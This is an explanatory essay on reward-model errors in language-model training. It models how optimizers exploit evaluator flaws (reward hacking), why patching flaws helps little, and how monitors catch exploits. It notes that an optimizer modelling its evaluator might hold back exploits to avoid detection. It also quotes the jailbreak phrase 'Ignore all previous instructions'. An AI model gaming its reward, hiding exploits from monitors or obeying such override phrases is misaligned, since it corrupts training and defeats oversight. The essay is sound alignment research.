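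This is reassuring about one mechanism in two fairly small models. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and a sample this size can easily miss a rare flaw. If one text in 10,000 were overrated, as in the chatbot example, a sample of 16,000 texts would have about a 20% chance of containing none. Zhang, Li and colleagues agree that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. For one set of experiments, they had to create heavy tails by raising the scores to powers as high as ten.

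Light tails alone don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true value fall under optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value are dependent, so that policies with high error also produce features people dislike. They also say that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models may have them while the open models don't.

### Errors where the training data are thin

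Large errors are most likely where the reward model had few examples to learn from, and optimization can move the policy there. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the damage for scores between 0 and 1. Let w be the probability of an answer under the new policy divided by its probability in the reward model's training data. The average error under the new policy equals the average of w times the error over the training data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

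average error under the new policy ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the training data),

where C is the square root of the average of w² over the training data. C is 1 if the policy produces the same mix of answers as the training data, and it grows as the policy moves to answers that were rare there.

Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except an empty table, which is worth 0 but gets a perfect 1. If one training answer in 10,000 is an empty table, the mean squared error is 0.0001 and the root mean squared error is 0.01, which looks excellent.

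| Share of empty tables under the new policy | C | Bound on average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 100.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Once a tenth of the answers are empty tables, the bound is almost equal to the actual error. If the training data contained no empty tables, C would be infinite and the bound would not limit the error. Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of a factor for new prompts and a factor for new answers. A factor of three for prompts and a factor of ten for answers could therefore multiply the training error by thirty.

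The bound limits the gap, but bounding the shortfall also requires good coverage of the answers the best policy would give. A reward model that underrates those answers can steer training away from them. Developers cannot simply calculate either bound, because both depend on the mean squared error between scores and true value, and preference labels only record which answer a rater chose.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) therefore ask, in their statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that a reward model be reliable on the outputs that optimization will lead the policy to produce, not just on held-out comparisons.

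### Spending on the tail

If the chatbot company looked for its evaluator's flaw by having people check random drafts, it would need about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance of seeing an overrated one. It could get the same chance with three checks by generating three batches of 10,000 drafts and checking only the top-scoring draft in each. Each batch has a 63% chance of containing an overrated draft, which would then be at the top. The company still has to generate and score 30,000 drafts, but that is usually much cheaper than having people read them.

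*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about reinforcement learning. It assumes that the proxy score depends only on true value but may put outputs in the wrong order, and derives how much weight each part of the ranking carries. The weight rises exponentially with the score. Under this formula, when the policy's KL divergence from the original is only 1.3 nats, the top-scoring tenth of the original outputs carries 63% of the weight. A reward model that ranks this top tenth correctly can misgrade most of the rest and still train a nearly optimal policy at moderate KL divergence.

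They tested the idea with AI judges that use written rubrics. A language model improved each rubric by comparing two answers and adding criteria that told them apart. On health questions, a policy trained with the original rubrics beat a reference model 21.7% of the time. Refining the rubrics with one comparison of good answers raised this to 22.4%, with one comparison of excellent answers to 26.5%, and with four comparisons of varied excellent answers to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the policy's answers against the reference model's, which could inflate these gains, but scores on a separate health benchmark also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351.

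A developer who collects only excellent answers could miss the chatbot's flaw, because the overrated drafts are mediocre. The developer needs to check the highest-scoring outputs, whether they are good or bad.

Extra data from thinly covered regions helps only if the reward model learns from it. Suppose the developer makes empty tables 1% of the training data instead of 0.01%. For a policy that produces them half the time, C falls from 50 to 5. If the reward model still gives every empty table a 1, its root mean squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.1, and the bound stays at 0.5. But the error now counts a hundred times as much in training, so training is more likely to correct it.

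Liu and colleagues note that using several reward models can also help. Suppose five models score the chatbot's drafts, and one overrates the stock phrase while the other four score it near 0. The average is 4, which would still beat the best of 1,000 ordinary drafts at about 3.5. Subtracting the standard deviation of the five scores, which is 8, would put the overrated draft far below the ordinary ones. But this penalty would not help if all five models shared the flaw.

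Capping the score takes even less work, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. A cap limits how much a policy can gain from very rare outputs, but it can't make an overrated draft score below a good one. It also discards information when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

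Checking the top-scoring drafts finds only flaws that appear in the sample. A phrase that occurs in one draft in a billion would almost certainly be absent from a sample of 30,000, but training could later make it common.

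## Why can fixing most flaws buy little against an optimizer that looks for them?

If an evaluator overrates a phrase that occurs in one draft in a billion, that flaw adds almost nothing to its average error, but an optimizer that looks for flaws may use the phrase all the time. The harm such an optimizer can do depends on the evaluator's errors on every output the optimizer can produce, including outputs that nobody has seen yet.

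### What the largest error guarantees

Suppose the evaluator never overrates or underrates any output by more than D points. Write V for true value and S for proxy score. Call the output with the highest true value "best" and the output with the highest proxy score "winner". Then

V(best) ≤ S(best) + D, because the evaluator underrates the best output by at most D,

S(best) ≤ S(winner), because no output scores higher than the winner, and

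S(winner) ≤ V(winner) + D, because the evaluator overrates the winner by at most D.

Together these give V(best) ≤ V(winner) + 2D, so the shortfall is at most 2D. The proof doesn't depend on how the optimizer searches, so this limit holds even if the optimizer knows the evaluator perfectly. The shortfall can come very close to the limit. With D = 3, an answer worth 9 that scores 6 loses to one worth 3.1 that scores 6.1, so the shortfall is 5.9 and the limit is 6.

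In the earlier example with six answers, the largest error was 7, so the shortfall was guaranteed to be at most 14. Removing the small errors didn't change that limit, but the patch lowered it to 4.

Average error can fall a long way without changing the guarantee. If an evaluator overrates one output in 100 by 5 points and is right about the rest, its average error is 0.05. Fixing 99% of those mistakes lowers the average to 0.0005, but the largest error, D, is still 5. Because this evaluator never underrates anything, the limit on the shortfall is D instead of 2D. The shortfall could therefore still be close to 5, but only if the optimizer reaches one of the remaining mistakes.

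### Counting the flaws that remain

In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore compare computer security to the defense of a medieval city. If each family guards its own stretch of wall, the city's safety depends on the laziest family. In a war of attrition, everyone's efforts add up. Averaging several raters' scores is like the war of attrition, since every rater with independent errors helps a little. Patching an evaluator's flaws is more like guarding the wall, because an optimizer that looks for flaws can exploit any that remain.

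A simple model shows how much more. Suppose an evaluator has K flaws, and any of them lets the policy score higher than it would by doing the task well. Over a training run, the optimizer finds each flaw with probability p, independently of the others. The developer has patched a fraction f of the flaws, without knowing which ones the optimizer would have found. One flaw is enough to spoil the run, because training reinforces whatever scores highest. The chance that the optimizer finds at least one is

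1 − (1 − p)^(K(1 − f)).

The table gives this chance for 1,000 flaws and three strengths of search.

| Share patched | Flaws left | p = 0.001% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1.0% | 99.996% | over 99.999% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.5% | 99.3% | over 99.999% |
| 90% | 100 | 0.1% | 63.4% | 99.997% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.01% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 10% |

When the search is very weak, as in best-of-n with few samples, patching 90% of the flaws removes 90% of the risk. When the optimizer has a p = 1% chance of finding any given flaw, the same patching removes about a third of the risk, and at p = 10% it removes almost none. The benefit depends on how many of the remaining flaws the optimizer can expect to find, which is p times the number left. If that number is well below one, patching reduces risk in proportion to the share of flaws fixed. If it is well above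 one, the optimizer will almost certainly find another flaw, so patching changes the risk very little.

With p = 1%, the first 500 patches lower the chance of a hacked run by 0.7 percentage points, the next 400 by 36 points, the next 90 by 54 points and the last ten by 9.6 points. When m flaws are left, patching one of them lowers the chance by p(1 − p)^(m−1). This is about 0.00004 percentage points with a thousand flaws left and 0.9 points with ten left, a reduction about 20,000 times as large. If a hacked run is worthless and every other run is equally good, true value rises in proportion to the drop in the chance of a hacked run.

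The number of flaws a developer can tolerate doesn't depend on how many there were at the start. To keep the chance below 10% when p = 1%, the developer can leave at most ten. That requires patching 90% of the flaws in an evaluator that began with 100, but 99.99% in one that began with 100,000. Security researchers discuss this as whether flaws are sparse or dense. In a text archived on the Dailydave mailing list, Dan Geer takes up the question from Bruce Schneier and argues that removing one flaw is a real improvement if there are six, but has no detectable value if there are six thousand.

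Geer's conclusion is right about one patch but could mislead someone planning a long series of them. In the middle column, patches 901 to 990 would do more good than the first 900 combined. But almost two runs in three still go wrong after the first 900, so a developer might reasonably decide at that point that patching doesn't work.

The probability p also grows with the amount of search. If the optimizer finds each flaw at a constant rate, patching 90% of them lowers p as much as cutting the search to a tenth of its length. A developer who patches 90% of the flaws and then trains for ten times as long is back at the original risk.

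### Flaws of unequal size

In the counting model, all flaws do equal harm. Suppose instead that the optimizer finds every flaw and uses the one that scores highest. Honest work is worth 8 and scores 8, while exploiting a flaw produces a worthless answer. One evaluator has ten flaws that score 20, 19, 18 and so on down to 11. Another has ten flaws whose scores halve each time, starting with 20, 10, 5 and 2.5. The developer patches the highest-scoring flaw first.

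| Patches | Slowly falling: winning score | True value | Halving: winning score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 19 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Patching the highest-scoring flaw lowers the winning score only by the gap between its score and the next highest. For the first evaluator, that gap is one point per patch, and true value stays at zero until the tenth patch. For the second, honest work wins after two patches, because the third flaw scores less than honest work does. Patching any other flaw has no immediate effect, so a developer who fixed the nine lesser flaws in either evaluator would see no change in the winning score or in true value.

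The benefit of patching flaws at random also depends on how their scores are distributed. If 1,000 flaws have scores spread evenly between 10 and 20, the highest-scoring one averages 19.99. After the developer patches a random 90%, the highest remaining score still averages 19.90, and after 99% it averages 19.1. If the scores instead follow a power law, with a share 1/x² of flaws scoring above x, the highest score is typically about 38 among all 1,000 flaws, 12 among the 100 left after patching 90%, and 4 among the ten left after patching 99%. A score of 4 is lower than that of honest work. Heavy tails make selection dangerous, but they also mean that a few flaws account for most of the overrating, so patching can be more effective than when flaws are similar in size.

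### Two bug hunters

Software has had this problem for decades. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson imagined an operating system with a million bugs, each found on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, who wants to break into an army computer, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends it, has the source code, dozens of experts and 10 million hours of testing a year.

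With a million bugs, one turns up about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one a year. Anderson says Brian finds 100,000 in the same year, with only a 10% chance that Paddy's bug is among them. Anderson's own inputs actually give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which makes Brian's position even worse. At that rate, after ten years Paddy has about ten bugs, and the chance that Brian has found any given one is still only about 10%.

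The counting model shows that Anderson's argument depends more on the number of bugs than on patches being useless until nearly all the bugs are fixed. Paddy can expect to find about one bug a year, so patches are still worth something close to their share of the total, but Brian's 10,000 patches fix only 1% of the bugs. They lower Paddy's chance of finding a bug in a given year from 63.2% to 62.8%. To get it below 10%, Brian would have to remove about 895,000 bugs, which would take him roughly 225 years of random testing.

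It is less clear how far this applies to AI. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, argue that safety training has entered the same kind of arms race. Attacking a language model in a new way can require only a new prompt, while defenses take substantial work and generalize poorly. They note that the instruction "Ignore all previous instructions" could override the developer's instructions in OpenAI's models for 22 months. But this evidence concerns people attacking finished models. For reward hacking, they rely mostly on an analogy with internet routing, where a network operator can attract traffic by announcing false routes. The analogy makes it plausible that an evaluator's flaws are also easier to exploit than to fix, but it doesn't show how many flaws an evaluator has or how quickly training finds them.

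### How close the nearest error is

In spaces with many dimensions, errors can be extremely rare and still lie close to almost every point, so an optimizer may not have to search for long to find one. Researchers first noticed this in image classifiers, which often label an image correctly but mislabel it after a change too small for people to see. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples.

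Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, studied a much simpler task. A classifier receives a point in n-dimensional space and has to decide whether it lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a larger one of radius 1.3. They proved that if the classifier misjudges a share μ of the points on the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

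Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. The limit applies to every classifier, however it works.

This is because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever direction one picks as the pole. In 500 dimensions, a random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of about 0.045. A given share of errors is farthest from other points, on average, when the errors are gathered in a cap around a pole. But a cap that contains 1% of the sphere reaches down to a height of about 0.10, so most points are close to its edge.

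Cutting the error rate a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, raises Φ⁻¹ of the accuracy from 2.33 to 3.72, which moves the nearest error only about 60% further away. Doubling the original distance would require cutting the 1% error rate by a factor of about 6,000.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a neural network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and tested it on 20 million more, and it made no mistakes on the test. A search that followed the network's gradients still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Across 60 networks of three kinds, trained on different amounts of data, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical limit whenever the researchers could measure the error rate.

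They also trained a simpler network whose errors they could work out exactly. With a million training examples, it had an estimated error rate of about one in 10²⁰, yet 325 of its 500 learned coefficients were outside the range that a perfect classifier needs. The wrong coefficients canceled out on ordinary points, but an optimizer could find points where they didn't. When the researchers started this network from a perfect solution and kept training it to reduce average loss, that loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose sharply and adversarial examples reappeared after 1,000 steps.

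But with unlimited training data, the same simple network reached a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples. The search also found no errors in the more complex network when the task had fewer than 100 dimensions.

The theorem is harder to apply to real data. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data but was 6.59 units from the average image. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 units away, so in principle a classifier could be about five times more robust without making fewer mistakes on ordinary images. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives an example on a 100-dimensional sphere where a classifier becomes quite robust once both classes occupy small regions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the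 sphere result as a warning about geometry and says it probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

For a reward model, distance would mean how much an optimizer has to change an ordinary answer before the model misjudges it. The sphere result shows that this distance can stay small while the error rate falls enormously. Experiments would have to establish whether the same happens for answers in ordinary language, and the MNIST example suggests that this could depend heavily on where the remaining errors lie.

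### When one fix removes many flaws

The counting model assumes that each patch removes one flaw, but a single change can remove a whole class of them. Anderson notes that half of an operating system's critical bugs might be stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it, and that a new compiler could perhaps remove them all. Williams-King and colleagues put memory errors at about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities. Programmers can prevent nearly all of them by using a language such as Rust, which checks memory access automatically.

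With K = 1,000 and p = 1%, removing 70% of the flaws in one step lowers the chance of a hacked run only to 95.1%. Fixing shared causes helps much more if those causes cover all the flaws. Suppose the thousand flaws come from 20 causes, with 50 flaws each. Fixing ten causes leaves the chance at 99.3%, fixing 18 leaves it at 63.4%, and fixing all 20 reduces it to zero. Most of the benefit still comes late, but the developer needs 20 fixes instead of 1,000. For example, a reward model that overrates length may have hundreds of flaws that all work by padding the answer, and one correction for length could remove them together.

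Shared causes can also help the optimizer. Anderson writes that the processors banks used to protect cash machine PINs attracted little outside attention for about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. In the model, finding one flaw would raise the probability of finding the others with the same cause.

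### When the easiest flaws go first

Developers tend to find the easy flaws first, and these may be the ones the optimizer would have found. Suppose ten of the thousand flaws each have a 50% chance of turning up in training, and the other 990 each have a 0.01% chance. Patching the ten easy flaws lowers the chance of a hacked run from 99.9% to 9.4%, while patching only the 990 hard ones leaves it at 99.9%. Fixing the easy 1% of flaws therefore helps about as much as fixing 99% of them would if all were equally easy to find. But if a later training run searches a hundred times as much, each hard flaw has about a 1% chance of turning up, and the risk goes back above 99.9% even with the easy flaws patched.

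Real flaws probably vary more gradually in how hard they are to find. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* describes a model in which bugs have many different levels of difficulty and testers fix each one as they find it. After t hours of testing, the failure rate is roughly c/t, where c depends on the initial quality of the code. An optimizer that searches for a much shorter time T can then expect to find about cT/t flaws. Ten times as much testing therefore cuts both the failure rate and the expected number of flaws found by about a factor of ten. But if training runs become ten times longer, the developer needs ten times as much testing to keep the risk the same.

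In the same model, secrecy helps if it slows outsiders but not the developer's own testers. If outsiders take λ times as long to find a bug because they can't see the source code, the failure rate they experience falls by a factor of λ. But if the testers couldn't see the code either, they will have found fewer bugs, and the two effects cancel. By analogy, hiding an AI judge's rubric from the policy could help if the developer's testers can read it, though the policy can still learn something about the rubric from its scores in training.

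All this depends on defenders finding the flaws that attackers would have found. Eric Rescorla, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, discusses Anderson's argument that many rare vulnerabilities favor the attacker, because finding one is easier than finding them all. He concluded that removing one bug from a program like Windows makes little difference to an attacker's chance of finding another. According to Anderson and Moore, however, Andy Ozment found that different people were likely to rediscover the same vulnerabilities in a Unix operating system. Anderson's *Security Engineering* (2020) adds that Ozment and Stuart Schechter saw discoveries of new vulnerabilities decline over six years in the core of OpenBSD, another Unix system. One would expect such a decline if patching had been using up the supply of vulnerabilities, though it could also mean that people were searching less.

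### When attempts at exploitation are visible

A monitor can reduce the harm from flaws that the developer hasn't patched. Suppose it catches 90% of exploits during training and the developer cancels the rewards for those exploits. In the model, p, the chance that any one flaw leads to a hacked run, falls from 1% to 0.1%. With 100 flaws left, the chance of a hacked run falls from 63.4% to 9.5%, about as much as if the developer had patched 90 of them. With 1,000 flaws left, the chance is 63% even with the monitor. If the monitor always misses the same kinds of exploit, p doesn't fall for the flaws that allow them.

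The developer could instead stop the whole run at the first exploit the monitor catches. The monitor then has only a 10% chance of missing the first exploit, even if there are thousands of flaws. But if the developer patches each caught flaw and restarts the run, the chance of catching ten exploits in a row is 35%.

Detection can also deter an attacker who has something to lose. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) explains that browser makers long aimed to make exploits so expensive that even rich attackers would hesitate to use one and risk revealing it. An optimizer that models its evaluator might hold back for a similar reason. A policy that drifts toward the evaluator's flaws during reinforcement learning has no such reason, although penalizing caught exploits still makes them less common.

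### When few flaws are left

Some developers do remove enough bugs that each further patch matters. Williams-King and colleagues cite figures of 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines for ordinary professional software, against 0.01 for a NASA program of 400,000 lines. At those rates, the NASA program has about four bugs, while ordinary software of the same length has 6,000 to 20,000. NASA spent about $30 million a year on the program. Anderson's cheaper alternative is to make the security-critical part of a system small enough that testers can find all its bugs. For an evaluator, this could mean accepting answers only in a form that a simple program can check completely, where the task allows it.

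Mozilla argues that defenders can now find every flaw even in a large program, because the number of flaws is finite and cheap automated search takes away the advantage of an attacker who spends months looking for one bug. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 helped Mozilla find and fix 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser. An early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 more, which shows that a search can miss many more flaws than it finds. Mozilla's figures count only the flaws it fixed, so they don't show how many remain.

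Geer proposed estimating the total number of flaws from the overlap between independent testers. If one team finds 50 flaws and another finds 40, and 10 of these are the same, the second team has found a fifth of the first team's flaws. If it also found about a fifth of all flaws, there are about 200 in total. Commenters on Schneier on Security's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015) objected that some flaws are easier to find than others, and that new tools can suddenly make hard ones easy. Two teams with the same tools will tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the estimate too low. A large overlap is therefore weak evidence that few flaws are left, though a small one is still a good reason to expect many more.

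The number of flaws can also grow. Anderson expects newly added code to dominate the reliability of software, and retraining a reward model may likewise create new flaws. If each new version adds 10 flaws and the developer then removes half of all flaws, the number left after each round settles at 10. With p = 1%, the chance of a hacked run is then 9.6%. If each version adds 100 flaws, the number settles at 100 and the chance at 63.4%, and more rounds of the same patching don't lower either.

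## Do more accurate reward models produce better language models?

The models so far describe idealized evaluators. Testing them requires optimizing a language model against a real reward model and then measuring true value, which would take a huge number of human ratings. Most researchers instead use a gold reward model, a separate model whose scores they treat as true value. In these experiments, more accurate reward models usually give better results in best-of-n. The relation is weaker under reinforcement learning, and it can disappear above a moderate level of accuracy.

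### Two curves that rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured this relation in 2022. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 models to follow instructions. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the policy's scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

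The gold score typically rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The starting policy's average score counts as zero. A larger α makes true value climb faster, and a larger β makes the curve bend down sooner. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

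Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). Halving β therefore doubles the highest gold score, but reaching it takes four times the KL divergence. The next table uses invented coefficients, with α = 1, to show what a developer would gain before reaching the peak.

| Samples | Gold score, β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.17 | 1.26 |
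| 1,000 | 1.25 | 1.84 | 2.14 |
| 60,000 | 1.16 | 2.16 | 2.66 |

In best-of-n, the gold score would be αd if β were zero. A positive β lowers it by β times the KL divergence, so halving β halves that reduction at any number of samples. The same decrease in β raises the score more when optimization is stronger. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 0.18 at 16 samples and 1.00 at 60,000.

### What larger reward models and more data bought

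In best-of-n, α rose and β fell smoothly as the proxy reward models got larger, roughly with the logarithm of parameter count. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit every size with the same α, varying only β. A larger reward model therefore helped there almost entirely by making the curve bend down less.

At a fixed distance from the starting policy, the gold score changes linearly with both coefficients, so a logarithmic trend means that each tenfold increase in reward model size raises the score by about the same amount. Going from 3 million to 30 million parameters should help about as much as going from 300 million to 3 billion, which takes far more compute. For both optimizers, each added parameter helps less as the reward model grows over this range. The curves show no sign that gains appear only once the reward model is nearly perfect.

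Reward models of every size needed more than about 2,000 training comparisons to do much better than guessing. A model that gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of winning has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The average loss on the test pairs was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684 and did not improve the gold score after optimization.

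This threshold is quite different from the one in the flaw-counting model, where most of the benefit comes when few flaws are left. Here the first 2,000 comparisons improved accuracy too little to increase true value. Above the threshold, more data helped reward models of every size.

The researchers also guessed that two reward models with the same loss on the test pairs would hold up equally well under optimization, whether they reached that loss through model size or training data. They describe their best-of-1,000 results as weak support for this. If the guess were right, a developer could predict the value of any improvement to a reward model from that loss alone.

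A stronger policy did not exploit the reward model more. When the researchers replaced the policy with one of 6 billion parameters, it gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was almost the same. They compared only two policy sizes. They also considered their models too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could. Their results therefore apply to optimizers that reach an evaluator's flaws through blind sampling or drift, but not to those that model the evaluator.

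### Why normal noise cannot bend the curve

In the normal-noise model, average true value always rises with the average score, however noisy the evaluator is. The falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues saw must therefore come from errors that have heavier tails than a normal distribution or that depend on the kind of output.

The model does account for the α term, under which true value grows in proportion to the square root of KL divergence. The researchers interpret the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score as regressional Goodhart. They attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as the policy moves toward unusual outputs. On this interpretation, larger reward models are less noisy and also generalize better to such outputs. But a good fit does not prove which mechanism produced the curve.

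The averages hide how much the gold score can vary on a single question. One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, a proxy of 12 million parameters chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it chose an answer about tornadoes, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it chose a definition of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55.

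The gold model therefore scored the pothole above the correct answer. An experiment of this kind measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, so it treats the gold model's mistakes as correct. If a proxy has learned some of those mistakes, the real shortfall may be larger than the measured one.

### Ten reward models with different amounts of label noise

Wen and colleagues tested whether pairwise accuracy predicts the outcome of optimization. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which made 90 proxy-gold pairs. For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues. They also optimized a policy against the proxy and measured its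 improvement as a share of the improvement from optimizing against the gold model.

The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree completely, was 0.75 for best-of-1,280 and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Kendall's tau, which is easier to interpret, was 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.47 for reinforcement learning. This means that the more accurate of two reward models gave the better result about 83% of the time in best-of-n and 73% of the time in reinforcement learning.

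Rank correlations cannot show whether returns are proportional, because they ignore the size of the differences. The Pearson correlations, which measure how well a straight line fits, were 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for reinforcement learning, so a straight-line fit on accuracy explains about 57% of the variation in outcomes for the first and 41% for the second. This is moderate support for roughly proportional returns in best-of-n up to about 6 nats, and weaker support in reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning result also varies with the KL penalty. An appendix gives a Spearman correlation of 0.48 for the same reward models without a penalty and 0.67 with a moderate one.

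Reward models of similar accuracy could produce very different results. The gold score hardly fell with one gold model, even under strong best-of-n selection, but it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy with another gold model, which was trained on data with 15% of the labels reversed. This is evidence against using a single number to predict robustness, although Gao and colleagues were guessing about loss, not accuracy.

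Reward models' accuracy at comparing middling answers with poor ones best predicted best-of-n results, while accuracy at comparing top answers with middling ones best predicted reinforcement learning results. Wen and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning optimizes harder, so the policy produces more answers from the top of the ranking and the reward model has to be right about those. Accuracy on mathematics questions correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results in mathematics but only 0.15 with reinforcement learning results, possibly because training on one kind of question changes the policy's answers to others.

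Accuracy is likely to predict results in this design because the reward models differ only in label noise. When the researchers instead trained reward models on different amounts of data, accuracy correlated much less strongly with best-of-n results, perhaps because those models were so similar in accuracy.

### Where a higher benchmark score stops helping

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 partly to predict such results better. They used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to each question from seven tests, including mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

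That is strong evidence for steady returns in best-of-n, but only under light optimization, since best-of-16 moves the output distribution just 1.8 nats from the original model's. The researchers also chose a fairly weak model to write the answers. Stronger models got so many of the 16 right that the choice of reward model mattered less. The normal-noise formulas predict this, because a better evaluator adds less true value when the outputs differ less in quality.

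The 17 reinforcement learning runs started from the same policy, and each used a different reward model. The policy's average score over nine tests was 54.1 before training. The table gives nine of the 17 results. Its two columns of results come from different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
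| Trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Trained on reversed preferences | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Trained on reversed preferences | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Same model family as the policy | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same model family as the policy | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Same model family as the policy | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Same model family as the policy | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Different starting model | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
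| Different starting model | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Replacing a terrible reward model with a decent one made a large difference, but further gains in accuracy brought no measurable improvement. Nine reward models from the policy's own family, trained on similar prompts, had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7. The policies they produced all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the higher-scoring reward models did not consistently produce better policies.

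The preference data or the tests, rather than the reward models, may have caused the plateau. A comparable policy trained directly on the same data, without a separate reward model, scored 60.3. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, so their results don't show how far true value fell if training continued past that point. A more robust reward model might have delayed or reduced that fall.

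The plateau also doesn't match what the flaw-counting model predicts for an evaluator with many flaws, because these policies all improved by five or six points.

The most surprising result is in the bottom row of the table. That reward model had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and made the best choices in best-of-16, but reinforcement learning against it barely improved the policy. It started from a Llama model outside the policy's immediate family. Reward models from the same family also did worse when their training prompts came from a different source than the reinforcement learning prompts, with results of 57.0 and 58.5. Using a weaker KL penalty in repeat runs for the reward models with a different starting model did not close the gap, and other benchmarks did not predict it either.

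The cause of the poor training results isn't clear. The researchers found that reward models slightly favor text from their own starting model, but did not show that this explains the results. They recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of using the high-scoring one directly.

### Perfect rankings that teach slowly

The spread of scores matters in reinforcement learning as well as their order, as Razin and colleagues proved.

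Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a formula that shows why. A language model's policy assigns each answer a number, called a logit, and answers with higher logits are more probable. In a simplified setting where answers don't share features, the logit of answer y grows at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its score and V is the policy's average score. Suppose two answers are equally likely and the better one scores 1 while the other scores 0. The average is 0.5, so the better answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the scores are 0.51 and 0.49, the ranking is the same but the rate is 0.005, which is fifty times slower.

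Multiplying every score by fifty would solve the problem in this example. It would not help if the reward model separated the answers widely on some prompts and hardly at all on others, because the policy would still learn much faster from the first set of prompts.

Two reward models with equal pairwise accuracy can therefore be equally useful for best-of-n but very unequal for training.

### Mistakes that help

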